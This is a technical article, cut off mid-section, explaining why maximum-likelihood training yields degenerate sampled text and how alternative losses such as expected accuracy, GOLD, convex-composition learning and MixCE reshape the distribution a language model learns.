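# Alternatives to maximum-likelihood training for autoregressive language models

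## Maximum-likelihood training and the faults of sampled text

Given the beginning of a text, an autoregressive language model outputs a probability for every token that might come next. Tokens are words, fragments of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary, usually of tens of thousands of entries. To generate text, software draws a token according to the model's probabilities, appends it and runs the model again. Chatbots and coding assistants use such models.

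Developers almost always start by training an autoregressive language model with maximum likelihood estimation (MLE), adjusting its parameters to make the tokens in a large body of real text as probable as possible. The method is simple and has scaled very well. But text sampled directly from the resulting probabilities tends to become incoherent, and text built from the most likely continuations tends to repeat itself. Developers usually address these faults by altering the probabilities during generation. Over the past decade, researchers have also tried to address them during training, by replacing the maximum-likelihood loss (the quantity that training minimizes) with a different one or by adding a second loss to it.

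### From next-token prediction to the probability of a text

A next-token predictor also defines a probability for a whole text, through the chain rule of probability. For a text of n tokens,

q(x₁ … xₙ) = q(x₁) · q(x₂ | x₁) · … · q(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁).

The chain rule is an identity that holds for any distribution over texts. So, as *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) points out, a model that writes one token at a time can in principle match the true distribution exactly. However, training may not find such a model.

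*Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson, Koller and colleagues, 2023) describes the last step in computing next-token probabilities. The network condenses the text so far into d numbers, called the hidden state. A matrix with one row per vocabulary entry converts the hidden state into one score, or logit, per token. The softmax function then exponentiates each logit and divides by the sum of the exponentials: q(i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). Because the exponential of any finite number is positive, every token receives some probability after every prefix, including tokens that grammar or sense rules out.

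During training, the model processes real text, and the loss at each position is −log q(observed token). With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.51 if the model gave the observed token a probability of 0.6, 2.30 if it gave 0.1, and 6.91 if it gave 0.001. MLE minimises the average of these losses, so it is also called negative log-likelihood (NLL) or cross-entropy training. Perplexity is the exponential of the same average. A perplexity of 12 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing uniformly at random among 12 tokens.

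### Forward and reverse KL

Suppose that after some prefix real text continues with one of three tokens, with probabilities p = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). The expected loss is the cross-entropy, −Σ p log q, and it splits in two:

−Σ p log q = −Σ p log p + Σ p log(p/q).

The first term on the right is the entropy of p, which is 0.898 here and does not depend on q. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence KL(p‖q), also called forward KL, which is never negative and is zero only when q = p. Minimising cross-entropy therefore minimises forward KL. The same holds for whole texts, since the token losses add up to −log q(text).

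Reverse KL swaps the roles: KL(q‖p) = Σ q log(q/p). Forward KL averages over real text, reverse KL over the model's own text. Both reach zero only at q = p, so with unlimited data and a model able to represent any distribution, either would teach p. Real models fall short of that, and then the two measures rank mistakes very differently. Here are two faulty models, each with a tenth of the probability in the wrong place:

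| Model | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| (0.54, 0.27, 0.09), and 0.10 on a token that never follows in real text | 0.105 | infinite |
| (0.667, 0.333, 0): the third real token is gone | infinite | 0.105 |

Forward KL penalises a model heavily for leaving out real text but only lightly for producing unreal text. This property is called zero-avoiding, and the opposite property of reverse KL is called zero-forcing. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2023) argue in *MixCE* that MLE therefore only weakly penalises bad generations. This weakness matters more as texts get longer. If a model with a perplexity of 12 puts 1% of its probability on impossible tokens at every step, this adds only 0.01 to its loss per token, or about 0.4%. Yet 87% of the 200-token passages sampled from the model would contain at least one impossible token.

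The same imbalance shows up in the gradient, the direction in which a training step moves the parameters. *Tailoring Language Generation Models under Total Variation Distance* (Ji, Ke and colleagues, 2023) writes the forward-KL gradient for one sampled text as the gradient of the model's probability of that text, divided by that probability. A text with a tiny model probability therefore causes a very large update to make that text more likely, whether it is good but unusual prose or a scraping error.

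A one-dimensional example shows both tendencies. Suppose the real distribution has two equal bell-shaped peaks, at −4 and +4, each with standard deviation 1, and the model is a single bell curve. Forward KL is lowest when the curve has the same mean and variance as the real distribution, which puts its centre at 0 and its standard deviation at about 4.1. This curve covers both peaks but is highest midway between them, where its density is about 720 times the real density. About 37% of its samples fall between −2 and 2, compared with 2% of real samples. Reverse KL is lowest when the curve sits on one peak. Its samples then all look real, but it misses half of the real distribution, and the divergence is only log 2, about 0.69.

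Ji and colleagues fitted a curve to a toy distribution with one large peak and one small one. The curve that minimised forward KL spread out to cover the small peak and put considerable mass in the gap between the two. They call the corresponding error in language models data void overestimation, meaning that the model gives too much probability to random word strings and to corrupted near-copies of real sentences. They conjecture that this error is one of the main reasons for bad generated text, which is plausible, but a toy example cannot establish it.

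### Two patterns of degeneration

Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (*The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, 2019) documented the faults in text from GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI model with 762 million parameters. They gave it the openings of web documents and generated passages of up to 200 tokens with several decoding methods, which are rules for picking the next token from the model's probabilities.

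Unbiased sampling, which draws from the probabilities unchanged, gave incoherent text. As a continuation of a news story about unicorns in the Andes, it produced cattle called "Bolivian Cavalleros" and a muddled television interview about lunch. Greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token, and beam search, which extends a fixed number of the most likely partial texts, gave repetitive text. For the unicorn story, beam search kept repeating the name of a Mexican university. Greedy decoding ended in a loop in 73.7% of passages and beam search with 16 partial texts in 28.9%, compared with 0.28% for human text. For the vast majority of phrases that Holtzman and colleagues tried, each repetition raised the probability of the next, so loops reinforced themselves.

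Larger models and better data have reduced the problem but not eliminated it. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (*Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, 2025) gave competition mathematics problems to open reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering. They counted a response as looping if some run of 30 tokens appeared at least 20 times. Under greedy decoding, the 1.5-billion-parameter OpenThinker3 looped in 30% of responses, while QwQ-32B, the larger model whose outputs it was trained on, looped in 4%. *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026) found degenerate text in 6.8% of all generations, with rates of 1.9% for the DeepSeek family and 10.3% for Qwen.

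### Repairs at decoding time

Temperature raises every probability to the power 1/t and renormalises. On (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), a temperature of 0.5 gives (0.78, 0.20, 0.02) and a temperature of 2 gives (0.47, 0.33, 0.19); as t approaches 0 the rule becomes greedy decoding. Top-k sampling keeps only the k likeliest tokens. Top-p or nucleus sampling, which Holtzman and colleagues introduced, keeps the smallest set of likeliest tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a share p, so that the set grows after an open-ended prefix and shrinks after a constraining one. (This share is a decoding setting and has nothing to do with the data distribution p.)

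The effect of top-p depends on where the model's errors are. If the model spreads 0.10 of its probability in tiny amounts over thousands of impossible tokens, top-p at 0.9 removes them all and restores the true distribution. If the model puts that 0.10 on one impossible token, as the first faulty model above does, that token ranks above the real token at 0.09, so top-p keeps the impossible token and removes the real one. On a perfect model, top-p at 0.9 removes the third real token, which produces exactly the second faulty model.

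Finlayson and colleagues proved a guarantee for such cuts. If a model never underestimates a token's log-probability by more than δ, it never overestimates a token's probability by more than 1 − exp(−δ), so a cut-off at that level removes every token with a true probability of zero. But it also removes every valid token that the model gives a probability below the cut-off, which is 0.095 for δ = 0.1. Pipis and colleagues found that raising the temperature removed most loops, but the small models still wrote much longer answers than the large one. They call temperature a stopgap.

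### Competing explanations

Zhang and colleagues note that researchers do not agree on what causes degeneration. One possible cause is noise in the training data. Web text contains errors and junk, summarisation datasets contain invented facts, and forward KL forces the model to cover all of it. This explanation most directly motivates a new loss, since a loss that gives improbable samples less weight would ignore much of the noise, along with some rare good text.

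Researchers disagree about whether loops come from the training data or the network. Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, summarises the strongest evidence that the data is responsible. Li and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-2 on portions of text sorted by repetitiveness, found that more repetitive text led to more repetitive output, and confirmed the cause by dropping out attention to repeated words during training. Vera Zúñiga's own census started from 96 random points and repeatedly chose the most likely next token given only the last two. Pythia-160M got stuck on a single self-repeating token from 43% of the starts and GPT-Neo-125M from 5%, although the two models are similar in size and were trained on the same corpus. The comparison is observational and provides little evidence about ordinary prompts, but it suggests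 that the corpus is not the only cause of loops.

Others blame the softmax, which gives every token a nonzero probability. Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2025) stress in *Improving Diversity in Language Models* that real next-token distributions are sparse, because grammar and meaning exclude most of the vocabulary after most prefixes. Small excesses add up: if each of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens received one millionth too much probability, the excess would total 5% at every step. Holtzman and colleagues call these low-probability tokens the unreliable tail. However, nonzero probabilities alone cannot be the cause, because a softmax can make them arbitrarily close to zero. Finlayson and colleagues point to a firmer limit, the softmax bottleneck. If the hidden state has d numbers, the table of the model's log-probabilities over all prefixes has rank at most d + 1. If the true table has a higher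 rank, some error remains however long training lasts, and a different loss could change where the error falls but not eliminate it.

A third explanation is that errors build up during generation. In training, every prefix is real text, which is known as teacher forcing. In generation, the prefix is the model's own output, and an error may lead to prefixes unlike anything in the training data. This mismatch is called exposure bias. If each step goes wrong with probability ε, a text of H tokens is free of errors with probability (1 − ε)^H, which falls exponentially as H grows. Treating this as the probability of a good text assumes that models cannot recover from errors, but *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery* (2019) found that they mostly do. Self-generated prefixes caused only a limited loss of quality, and the loss did not grow with prefix length.

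*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) argues that the build-up of errors is not a fundamental limit of next-token prediction, and that the errors seen in practice may come from architecture, data or optimisation. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, measure error by squared Hellinger distance, a bounded measure of the difference between two distributions over whole texts. If the family of models contains the true distribution, the error of MLE shrinks with more data at a rate that does not depend on text length. If it does not, the error of MLE can be H times that of the best model in the family, where H is the text length. They also prove that every method that minimises a sum of per-token losses can have this factor of H in its error. Most of the proposed replacements for MLE minimise such sums, so the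 same worst case applies to them.

This result comes from the asymmetry of forward KL. In *Square-Root Error Amplification in Proper Autoregressive Learning*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observe that a context with probability ρ can add at most 2ρ to the squared Hellinger distance but on the order of ρH to the log loss. They build a one-parameter model in which a context that occurs once in H texts pulls the maximum-likelihood fit to a value badly wrong for the common context, even with infinite data and perfect optimisation. Their remedy for simple two-token models reweights whole texts and cuts the factor from H to at most the order of √H.

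Pipis and colleagues show how a limited model trained on sensible data can produce loops. Suppose the training text takes a step forward 70% of the time and goes back to the start 30% of the time, and the model cannot tell which of five possible forward steps is correct. The maximum-likelihood solution gives each step a probability of 0.14 and the return 0.30, so greedy decoding always goes back to the start.

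Some of the repetition comes from the decoding method, not from training. Holtzman and colleagues argue that people avoid stating the obvious, so human text is not the most probable text. Similarly, if a coin lands heads with probability 0.6, the most likely long sequence of flips is all heads, though a typical one is about 40% tails. Greedy decoding could therefore produce dull text even from a perfect model, so unbiased sampling is the fairer test of what a model has learned.

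### Measuring quality and diversity

Quality is the plausibility of each generated text as human writing. Diversity is the range of writing that a whole set of generated texts covers. The two can come apart completely, since a model that always writes the same excellent paragraph has the first and lacks the second. Holtzman and colleagues compared decoding methods on several measures at once:

| Decoding | Perplexity of output | Self-BLEU | Loops (%) | HUSE |
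|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human text | 12.38 | 0.31 | 0.28 | – |
| Greedy | 1.50 | 0.50 | 73.66 | – |
| Beam search, 16 | 1.48 | 0.44 | 28.94 | – |
| Unbiased sampling | 22.73 | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.67 |
| Temperature 0.9 | 10.25 | 0.35 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Top-k, 640 | 13.82 | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.94 |
| Top-p, 0.95 | 13.13 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.97 |

Perplexity has two uses that are easy to confuse. On held-out human text, it scores the model. MLE optimises this score directly, so other losses usually do worse on it, but it doesn't measure how varied the model's output is. On generated text, as in the table, the target is the perplexity of human text, not the lowest value. Loops have very low perplexity, so a filter that catches only high values lets them through, as *Low-Perplexity LLM-Generated Sequences and Where To Find Them* (2025) found.

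Self-BLEU comes from *Texygen* (2018), a benchmarking platform. BLEU counts the short word sequences, or n-grams, that a text shares with reference texts. Self-BLEU uses the other generated texts as references, so a lower score means more diversity. *Exploring Precision and Recall to assess the quality and diversity of LLMs* (Le Bronnec, Verine and colleagues, 2024) notes that a model that outputs random words would score perfectly. *Evaluation of Text Generation* (2020), a survey, cites reports that self-BLEU can fail to detect a model that has collapsed onto a few outputs.

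The share of distinct n-grams, which is the number of different n-grams divided by the total, measures variety within one text. Zhang and colleagues average this share over lengths one to four and call the result diversity. One minus the share for a single length n is seq-rep-n, a measure of repetition. Gibberish also scores well on these measures, and longer texts score worse because they naturally repeat more words. The repetition rate in the table is a cruder measure, the percentage of passages that end with a phrase of at least two tokens occurring three or more times in a row. It detects only such loops, and unbiased sampling has a lower rate than human text.

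HUSE measures how hard it is for a classifier to separate human from generated text, using human ratings of how typical each text is and the model's probability for it. Truncated methods score near zero because they give most real text zero probability, so for top-k and top-p Holtzman and colleagues mixed the original distribution back in with a weight of 0.1. MAUVE needs no human ratings. It converts human and generated texts into vectors with a pretrained language model, then summarises the gap between the two sets, over a range of trade-offs between the two kinds of error, as one number from 0 to 1. *MAUVE Scores for Generative Models* (2022) reports that the score needs such vectors to work well, so it misses any difference the vectors don't capture. It also depends on text length, and a single number doesn't show which kind of error is present. Against a reference of world and sport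 news, Le Bronnec and colleagues found nearly identical MAUVE scores for a set with only world news and a set that added business and science.

Precision and recall distinguish the two. Precision is the share of generated text that is plausible as real text, and recall is the share of real text that the generator can produce. The first faulty model above has precision 0.9 and recall 1, and the second has precision 1 and recall 0.9. Le Bronnec and colleagues estimate both measures by turning 4,000 human and 4,000 generated texts into vectors and drawing a ball around each vector that reaches its fourth-nearest neighbour from the same set. Estimated precision is the share of generated texts inside at least one human ball, and estimated recall is the share of human texts inside at least one generated ball. The estimates depend on the vectors and on the size of the balls, and larger balls raise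 both towards 1.

Taken literally, this definition gives every softmax model a recall of 1, because such a model gives every text a nonzero probability. Verine and colleagues therefore also use a version that compares densities, with a parameter λ. In this version, precision is Σ min(λp, q) and recall is Σ min(p, q/λ). Large values of λ reveal text that the model produces too often, and small values reveal real text that it produces far too rarely.

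### Can training replace the repairs?

Zhang and colleagues ask how to obtain a model distribution good enough to "obviate the need for these sampling strategies". Holtzman and colleagues doubted that training larger models with the standard per-word objectives would achieve this. Nguyen (2021), in *Language Model Evaluation in Open-ended Text Generation*, argues that if a new loss only equals a good decoding method, the decoding method is preferable because it requires fewer resources. A new loss should therefore beat MLE with well-tuned decoding, not just MLE with unbiased sampling. Since MLE already teaches the model p in the ideal case, a new loss can do better either by causing less harmful errors when data and model fall short of the ideal, or by deliberately targeting a distribution other than p.

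## How a token-level loss determines the distribution a model learns

A loss's population optimum is the distribution a model learns from it in the ideal case. MLE's optimum is the data distribution p, while most of the proposed replacements have an optimum that is a sharper or flatter version of p. A short calculation shows which of the two a given loss produces.

### The optimum condition

Many of the proposed losses depend only on q, the probability that the model gives to the observed token. They have the form −f(q), where f is increasing; MLE uses f = log. If token i follows a given prefix with probability pᵢ and the model gives it probability qᵢ, the average loss after that prefix is −Σ pᵢ f(qᵢ).

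Now move a tiny amount of probability ε from token j to token i. The average loss changes by −ε · [pᵢ f′(qᵢ) − pⱼ f′(qⱼ)], where f′ is the slope of f. If the two products differ, moving probability towards the token with the larger product lowers the loss. At the optimum no such move helps, so all tokens with nonzero probability have the same product:

pᵢ f′(qᵢ) = constant.

Suppose the loss on token i is −f(qᵢ), where qᵢ is the model's probability for that token and pᵢ is its true probability. The expected loss is stationary when pᵢf′(qᵢ) is the same for every token. For MLE, f is the logarithm, which has slope 1/q, so pᵢ/qᵢ is constant, and since both distributions sum to 1, q = p. The stationary point is a minimum when f is concave, meaning that each further gain in probability reduces the loss by less than the one before. If f is linear or convex, the minimum puts all the probability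 on one token.

Other methods keep the log-likelihood but multiply each observed token's gradient by a token weight w(q), which the optimiser treats as a fixed number. The average gradient is then Σ pᵢ w(qᵢ) ∇log qᵢ. Since ∇log q = ∇q/q, a loss −f whose slope is f′(q) = w(q)/q has exactly the same gradient, and the condition becomes

pᵢ w(qᵢ)/qᵢ = constant.

With w = q, the weighted loss is −q log q. If the optimiser differentiated through the weight instead of treating it as fixed, it would lower the probability of every observed token whose current probability is below 1/e, or about 0.37.

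Rearranging the condition gives qᵢ = pᵢ w(qᵢ) / Σⱼ pⱼ w(qⱼ). The learned distribution is therefore the data distribution with each token's probability multiplied by its weight and renormalized. If the weight rises with q, probability shifts from unlikely tokens to likely ones, so the learned distribution is sharper than p. MixCE and TaiLr both use such weights. If the weight falls with q, as it does in c-Div at orders above 1, the learned distribution is flatter than p.

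### Strict propriety and locality

A loss is strictly proper if, for every data distribution p, the average loss is lowest only when the model's distribution q equals p. The term comes from forecasting, where a strictly proper score rewards forecasters most for reporting the true probabilities. A loss is local if it depends only on the probability given to the outcome that occurred, so every loss of the form −f(q(observed token)) is local.

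The logarithm is the only function that makes a loss both proper and local. Shao, Meng and colleagues (2024) credit this theorem to Bernardo (1979) in *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*. The general form of the theorem is that any proper local score equals A log q + B, where A is a constant and B may depend on the outcome but not on the prediction.

The optimum condition gives a proof when every token shares the same function f. If the loss is strictly proper, q = p must satisfy the condition for every p, so p f′(p) must be equal across all the tokens of any distribution. For any two probabilities x and y, we can choose z small enough that x + z and y + z are both below 1. One three-token distribution then contains x and z, so x f′(x) = z f′(z), and another contains y and z, so y f′(y) = z f′(z). Hence q f′(q) is a constant A, and f(q) = A log q + B. The argument needs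 at least three tokens, because with only two, one probability determines the other. In that case, the squared loss (1 − q)² is both local and strictly proper.

Language models choose among tens of thousands of tokens, so replacing the logarithm with any other function of the observed token's probability changes the distribution the model learns. Some losses do this on purpose, such as those for translation that favour the most common answer. In TaiLr, the change is a side effect. The loss was meant to reduce the distance between q and p, but Verine and colleagues show that p is not its optimum.

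A different loss that still trains a model to match p cannot be local. The Brier score, for example, depends on the whole predicted distribution. Computing it over whole texts is impractical because the number of possible texts grows exponentially with length, but computing it over the next token is easy because the softmax already gives every token's probability. By the chain rule, a model that predicts the correct next-token distribution at every step also has the correct distribution over whole texts.

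### Expected accuracy

The simplest alternative to the logarithm is f(q) = q, which corresponds to a token weight of q. İrsoy (2019) studied it for classification in *On Expected Accuracy*. The loss is the negative of the average probability the classifier gives to the correct label. That average is the classifier's expected accuracy if it samples each label from its predicted probabilities. Raising the correct label's probability from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers the MLE loss by 0.69, while raising it from 0.45 to 0.55 lowers it by only 0.20. Both changes lower the expected-accuracy loss by the same amount, which İrsoy hoped would help the classifier get more borderline cases right.

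Since f′ = 1, the optimum condition would require pᵢ to be the same for every token, which is not true of real data. Moving probability to the most likely token always raises expected accuracy. In the example with p = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), a model with q = p has an expected accuracy of 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.46, and a model with q = (1, 0, 0) reaches 0.6. İrsoy points out this all-or-nothing optimum and considers it natural for a classifier, whose user wants the single best label. A language model at the same optimum would always choose the most common next token, so random sampling from it would give the same output as greedy decoding.

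Zhang and colleagues derive this loss as an approximation to reverse cross-entropy and warn that a model trained on it alone until convergence can only produce greedy output. *Dynamic Fine-Tuning*, the method in *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025), reaches the same loss from supervised fine-tuning (SFT). It rewrites the usual gradient as an average over the model's own responses, which introduces a factor of 1/q, and multiplies by q to cancel it. As *One-Token Rollout* (2025) notes, this amounts to weighting each token's loss by the model's probability for it. The stated aim is to stop a few improbable reference tokens from dominating the updates. Under ideal conditions, however, the trained model would still put all its probability on the most likely token.

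Expected accuracy is also hard to optimise from a poor start. When İrsoy trained a simple digit classifier to maximise it, the gradients were about a hundred times smaller than under MLE, progress stalled early, and one of the ten runs never recovered. A hundredfold higher learning rate did not help. İrsoy therefore added a small amount of log-likelihood, giving the "leaky" loss −q − 0.1 log q. Its token weight is q + 0.1, and its optimum in the example is about (0.90, 0.08, 0.02), so the rarer tokens keep some probability. MixCE has a token weight of the same form.

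### GOLD

*Text Generation by Learning from Demonstrations* (Pang and He, 2020) reaches nearly the same loss through reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to choose actions that earn rewards. Its algorithm, GOLD (generation by off-policy learning from demonstrations), is meant to reward the quality of the model's own outputs rather than coverage of human text. The prefix is the state, the next token is the action, and the model is the policy that chooses actions. The ideal reward for a token is the probability that a human would have written it.

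The standard method, policy gradient, samples texts from the model and raises the probability of each token in proportion to the reward that follows it. If most samples are gibberish, most rewards are zero and the model learns little. GOLD therefore trains only on the reference texts in the training data. Because humans wrote these texts, not the model, off-policy learning multiplies each text's contribution by an importance weight, which is the text's probability under the model divided by its probability under the human source.

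The exact importance weight for a token multiplies these ratios over all the tokens up to that point. Pang and He found that training with this weight was sensitive to settings and slow to converge, so they keep only the current token's ratio. They do not know the human probability in the denominator, so they treat it as a constant and drop it. The resulting weight is the model's probability q for the observed token, multiplied by an estimate of the future reward.

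Dropping the denominator from the ratio q/p changes what the model learns. With a reward of 1 for every reference token and the exact ratio, the average gradient would be Σ p · (q/p) · ∇log q = Σ ∇q, summed over the tokens that occur in real text. Training would then raise the total probability of real tokens without favouring common ones, and it would not change a model that already matched p. Without the denominator, the gradient is Σ p ∇q, the gradient of expected accuracy.

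One version of GOLD gives every reference a reward of 1. Two others score each token by its probability or log-probability under an MLE-trained model and sum the scores over the next few tokens, so typical references count for more than unusual ones. All versions start from an MLE-trained model and set a floor on the weight, which Pang and He tuned between 0 and 0.2. A floor above 0 prevents total collapse. With a reward of 1 and a weight of max(q, 0.1), the optimum in the example is (0.93, 0.05, 0.02).

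GOLD now also refers to a milder loss. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) replaces the weight with max(√q, 0.05) to stabilise training, and Verine and colleagues define GOLD by the weight √q. With the weight √q, the condition is that pᵢ/√qᵢ is constant, so q is proportional to p². In the example, squaring p gives (0.36, 0.09, 0.01), and dividing by the sum, 0.46, gives q = (0.78, 0.20, 0.02).

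| Token weight | Equivalent loss | Optimum for p = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (MLE) | −log q | (0.60, 0.30, 0.10) |
| √q (GOLD, square-root form) | −2√q | (0.78, 0.20, 0.02) |
| q + 0.1 (leaky expected accuracy) | −q − 0.1 log q | (0.90, 0.08, 0.02) |
| max(q, 0.1) (GOLD with a floor) | −q above 0.1, logarithmic below | (0.93, 0.05, 0.02) |
| q (expected accuracy) | −q | (1, 0, 0) |

In the ideal case, a model trained with the square-root form of GOLD learns the distribution that a perfectly fitted MLE model gives at temperature 0.5. More generally, with a weight of q to the power s, where s is between 0 and 1, the model learns p to the power 1/(1 − s), which is p at temperature 1 − s. The square-root form therefore has no advantage over lowering the decoding temperature in the ideal case. The decoding temperature is also easier to change, although sampling the GOLD model at temperature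 2 would recover p. No temperature can recover p from the distribution (1, 0, 0). Any advantage of GOLD has to come from training falling short of the ideal, which may also cause harm. When Verine and colleagues reran the square-root form on story writing, it nearly eliminated diversity.

Pang and He tested GOLD on question writing, news summarisation and German–English translation, where one good output is usually enough. GOLD raised the BLEU score from 20.68 to 21.98 for question writing with BART, a pretrained model, and from 34.64 to 35.45 for translation with a model trained from scratch. Human judges compared 200 pairs of outputs for each of three tasks. They preferred GOLD in 35% to 38% of pairs and MLE in 21.5% to 28.5%, and called the rest ties.

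GOLD learned sharper distributions than MLE, as the theory predicts. With a smaller, older question-writing model, switching from greedy decoding to sampling among the 20 most likely tokens cut MLE's BLEU score from 14.13 to 10.08, but GOLD's only from 16.06 to 15.38. Held-out perplexity was 29.25 under MLE and 158.45 under GOLD. In summarisation, GOLD's outputs contained only 1% to 2% fewer distinct words and phrases than MLE's, but this count measures variety across summaries of different articles. Pang and He acknowledge that GOLD may be unable to give varied good outputs for a single prompt, which matters in creative writing.

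### Convex-composition learning

Shao, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond MLE*, apply the same idea to whole texts, with a loss of −f(q(text)). They argue that for tasks such as translation, where the user wants the most probable output, changing the loss token by token does not lead a model to that output. A small example supports this claim. Suppose 60% of texts begin with A and continue in ten equally common ways, while 40% begin with B and continue in only one way. The most common text then begins with B. Squaring and renormalising the next-token probabilities, as the square-root form of GOLD does, raises the share of texts that begin with A to 69%. Doing the same to the probabilities of whole texts raises the share that begin with B to 82%.

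Shao and colleagues prove that any increasing f keeps texts in their true order of probability, and that a convex f puts all the probability on the most common text. But a convex f is nearly impossible to train with, because the gradient has a factor of q, the model's probability for the whole text, which is about 3 in 100 million for 25 tokens at 0.5 each. The logarithm's slope, 1/q, cancels this factor. A convex function's slope stays bounded as q approaches zero, so the gradient remains tiny.

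One solution is to apply an increasing convex function h to the log-probability, so that the loss is −h(log q). This multiplies each text's gradient by h′(log q), which is larger for likelier texts. The main theorem about this method compares the new optimum with that of the original concave function, here the logarithm. When texts are ranked from most to least likely, those above a certain rank have at least as much probability as before, and the rest have at most as much. Therefore, the entropy cannot rise, and the combined probability of the n likeliest texts cannot fall for any n.

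The theorem gives the direction of the change but not its size. The experiments used the loss −q(text)^(k/T), where T is the number of tokens in the text and k is a setting. With k = 1, this is the negative geometric mean of the token probabilities. Among texts of the same length, the optimum is proportional to p^(T/(T−k)). For 25 tokens and k = 1, the exponent is 1.04, so the optimum is barely sharper than p.

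For ordinary autoregressive translation models, the gains were correspondingly small. From English to German, BLEU rose from 26.48 to 26.92 with greedy decoding and from 27.57 to 27.78 with beam search, but stronger sharpening with k = 3 lowered the greedy score to 26.13. Shao and colleagues also fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA models on 52,000 instruction examples. Average BLEU across four translation directions rose from 17.59 to 19.43 for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 20.74 to 21.82 for the 13-billion-parameter model, although the larger model got worse in one direction. All the LLaMA translations came from beam search, so they give little evidence about sampled text.

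Shao and colleagues tested the new loss on a model that draws a random code to vary its translations, sampling three translations of each sentence. The loss raised BLEU against the reference from 16.23 to 23.35, but it also raised BLEU between the three translations from 29.52 to 91.91, so they had become nearly identical. This happened partly because the gradients of the new loss were so small that a competing term in the objective dominated training, and that term discourages the model from storing information in the random code.

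### Limited data, limited capacity and early stopping

The optimum condition assumes that training can set the probabilities after every prefix separately and that there is enough text to estimate p. In real data, most long prefixes occur only once, so the observed next-token distribution after them gives probability 1 to the token that followed and 0 to every other. Every increasing f has the same optimum for such data, so a network that memorised its training text would learn the same distribution under MLE, GOLD or expected accuracy. The losses lead to different results only because networks treat similar prefixes alike, which makes the p in the condition effectively an average over prefixes that the network does not distinguish.

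That average includes errors in the data. Suppose the three real tokens share 90% of the observed continuations and one junk token takes the other 10%. A model trained with MLE learns to produce the junk token 10% of the time. The square-root form of GOLD cuts this to 2.6%, but it also cuts the rarest real token from 9% to 2.1%. İrsoy's results are consistent with this. When 5% of the labels in a name-tagging task were random, accuracy fell from 97.36% to 97.12% with MLE but stayed at 97.37% with the leaky loss.

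A network with limited capacity cannot satisfy the condition after every prefix, so the token weights also determine which prefixes count most. With w = q and a well-fitted model, the average weight is 0.46 after the example prefix but 0.001 after a prefix with 1,000 equally likely continuations. Predictable positions can thus count hundreds of times more than open-ended ones, an effect that no decoding temperature can reproduce.

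The largest gains in *Beyond MLE* came from models with a severe capacity limit, which predict all the words of a translation at once, each independently of the others. If half the references read "thank you" and half "many thanks", MLE makes such a model write "many you" a quarter of the time. A model that concentrates on one translation avoids such mixtures. In English–German translation, one of these models improved from 11.22 to 20.45 BLEU.

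Training also stops long before it reaches an optimum, so the learned distribution depends on the starting model. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Log Likelihood*, show that the pull on the observed token's logit is w(q)(1 − q), where q is the model's probability for that token and w(q) is the loss's weight. For a token with a probability of 0.001, the pull is 0.999 under MLE, 0.03 with a weight of √q and 0.001 with a weight of q. The weighted losses therefore have little effect on tokens the model considers unlikely, which helps if those tokens are junk but hurts if the model hasn't learned them yet. Li and colleagues find that a weight of q beats MLE in mathematics, where the starting models already gave the training tokens an average probability of about 0.8, but loses on unfamiliar puzzles, where the average was about 0.01.

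For the same reason, researchers usually apply these losses to models already trained with MLE. Training then starts near p and moves towards the sharper optimum, and the learning rate and number of steps determine how far it gets. After GOLD training, BART's held-out perplexity on questions was 7.67, up from 5.96 under MLE. A fully collapsed model would have had a far higher perplexity, because it would have given most human-written questions a probability close to zero.

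## MixCE: mixing forward and reverse cross-entropy

İrsoy's leaky loss adds a little log-likelihood to expected accuracy so that the model does not collapse onto one token. MixCE has the same form, but is motivated by the criticism that forward cross-entropy, which MLE minimises, hardly penalises a model for generating text that people would never write. Zhang and colleagues therefore add reverse cross-entropy, which averages over the model's own text. This term cannot be computed because the true probabilities of real text are unknown, so they train with an approximation that behaves differently from the intended objective.

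### The ideal objective

Let p(x) be the probability of a whole text x under the data distribution and q(x) its probability under the model. The ideal MixCE objective is

η · [−Σ p(x) log q(x)] + (1 − η) · [−Σ q(x) log p(x)],

where the mixing ratio η lies between 0 and 1. The first bracket is the ordinary cross-entropy, so η = 1 gives MLE. The second is the reverse cross-entropy. It is the average surprise of a reader who knows exactly how likely each text is as human writing and who reads only what the model writes.

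Reverse cross-entropy is one part of reverse KL:

KL(q‖p) = −Σ q(x) log p(x) − H(q),

where H(q) is the entropy of the model's distribution. Minimising reverse KL therefore means writing plausible text and also keeping the output varied. Zhang and colleagues drop the entropy and keep only the plausibility part, because they consider reverse cross-entropy a better reflection of how a person would evaluate generated text. A reader judges whether a passage looks human and has no interest in how probable it was under the model. The forward term is then the only part of the objective that keeps the model's distribution broad.

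Dropping the entropy term from reverse KL changes the optimum. Any mixture of forward and reverse KL is minimized when q = p, but reverse cross-entropy alone is minimized when the model always generates the most probable text. In the three-token example, a model with q = p scores 0.90 and a model that always picks the top token scores 0.51, where lower is better. If that token is the whole text, the ideal MixCE objective with η = 0.5 is minimized at about q = (0.76, 0.20, 0.04), which is considerably sharper than p = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1).

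### From the ideal objective to a token weight

Reverse cross-entropy is hard to compute because it requires log p(x), and a corpus contains samples of human text but not their probabilities. Zhang and colleagues get around this in four steps, two of which are exact.

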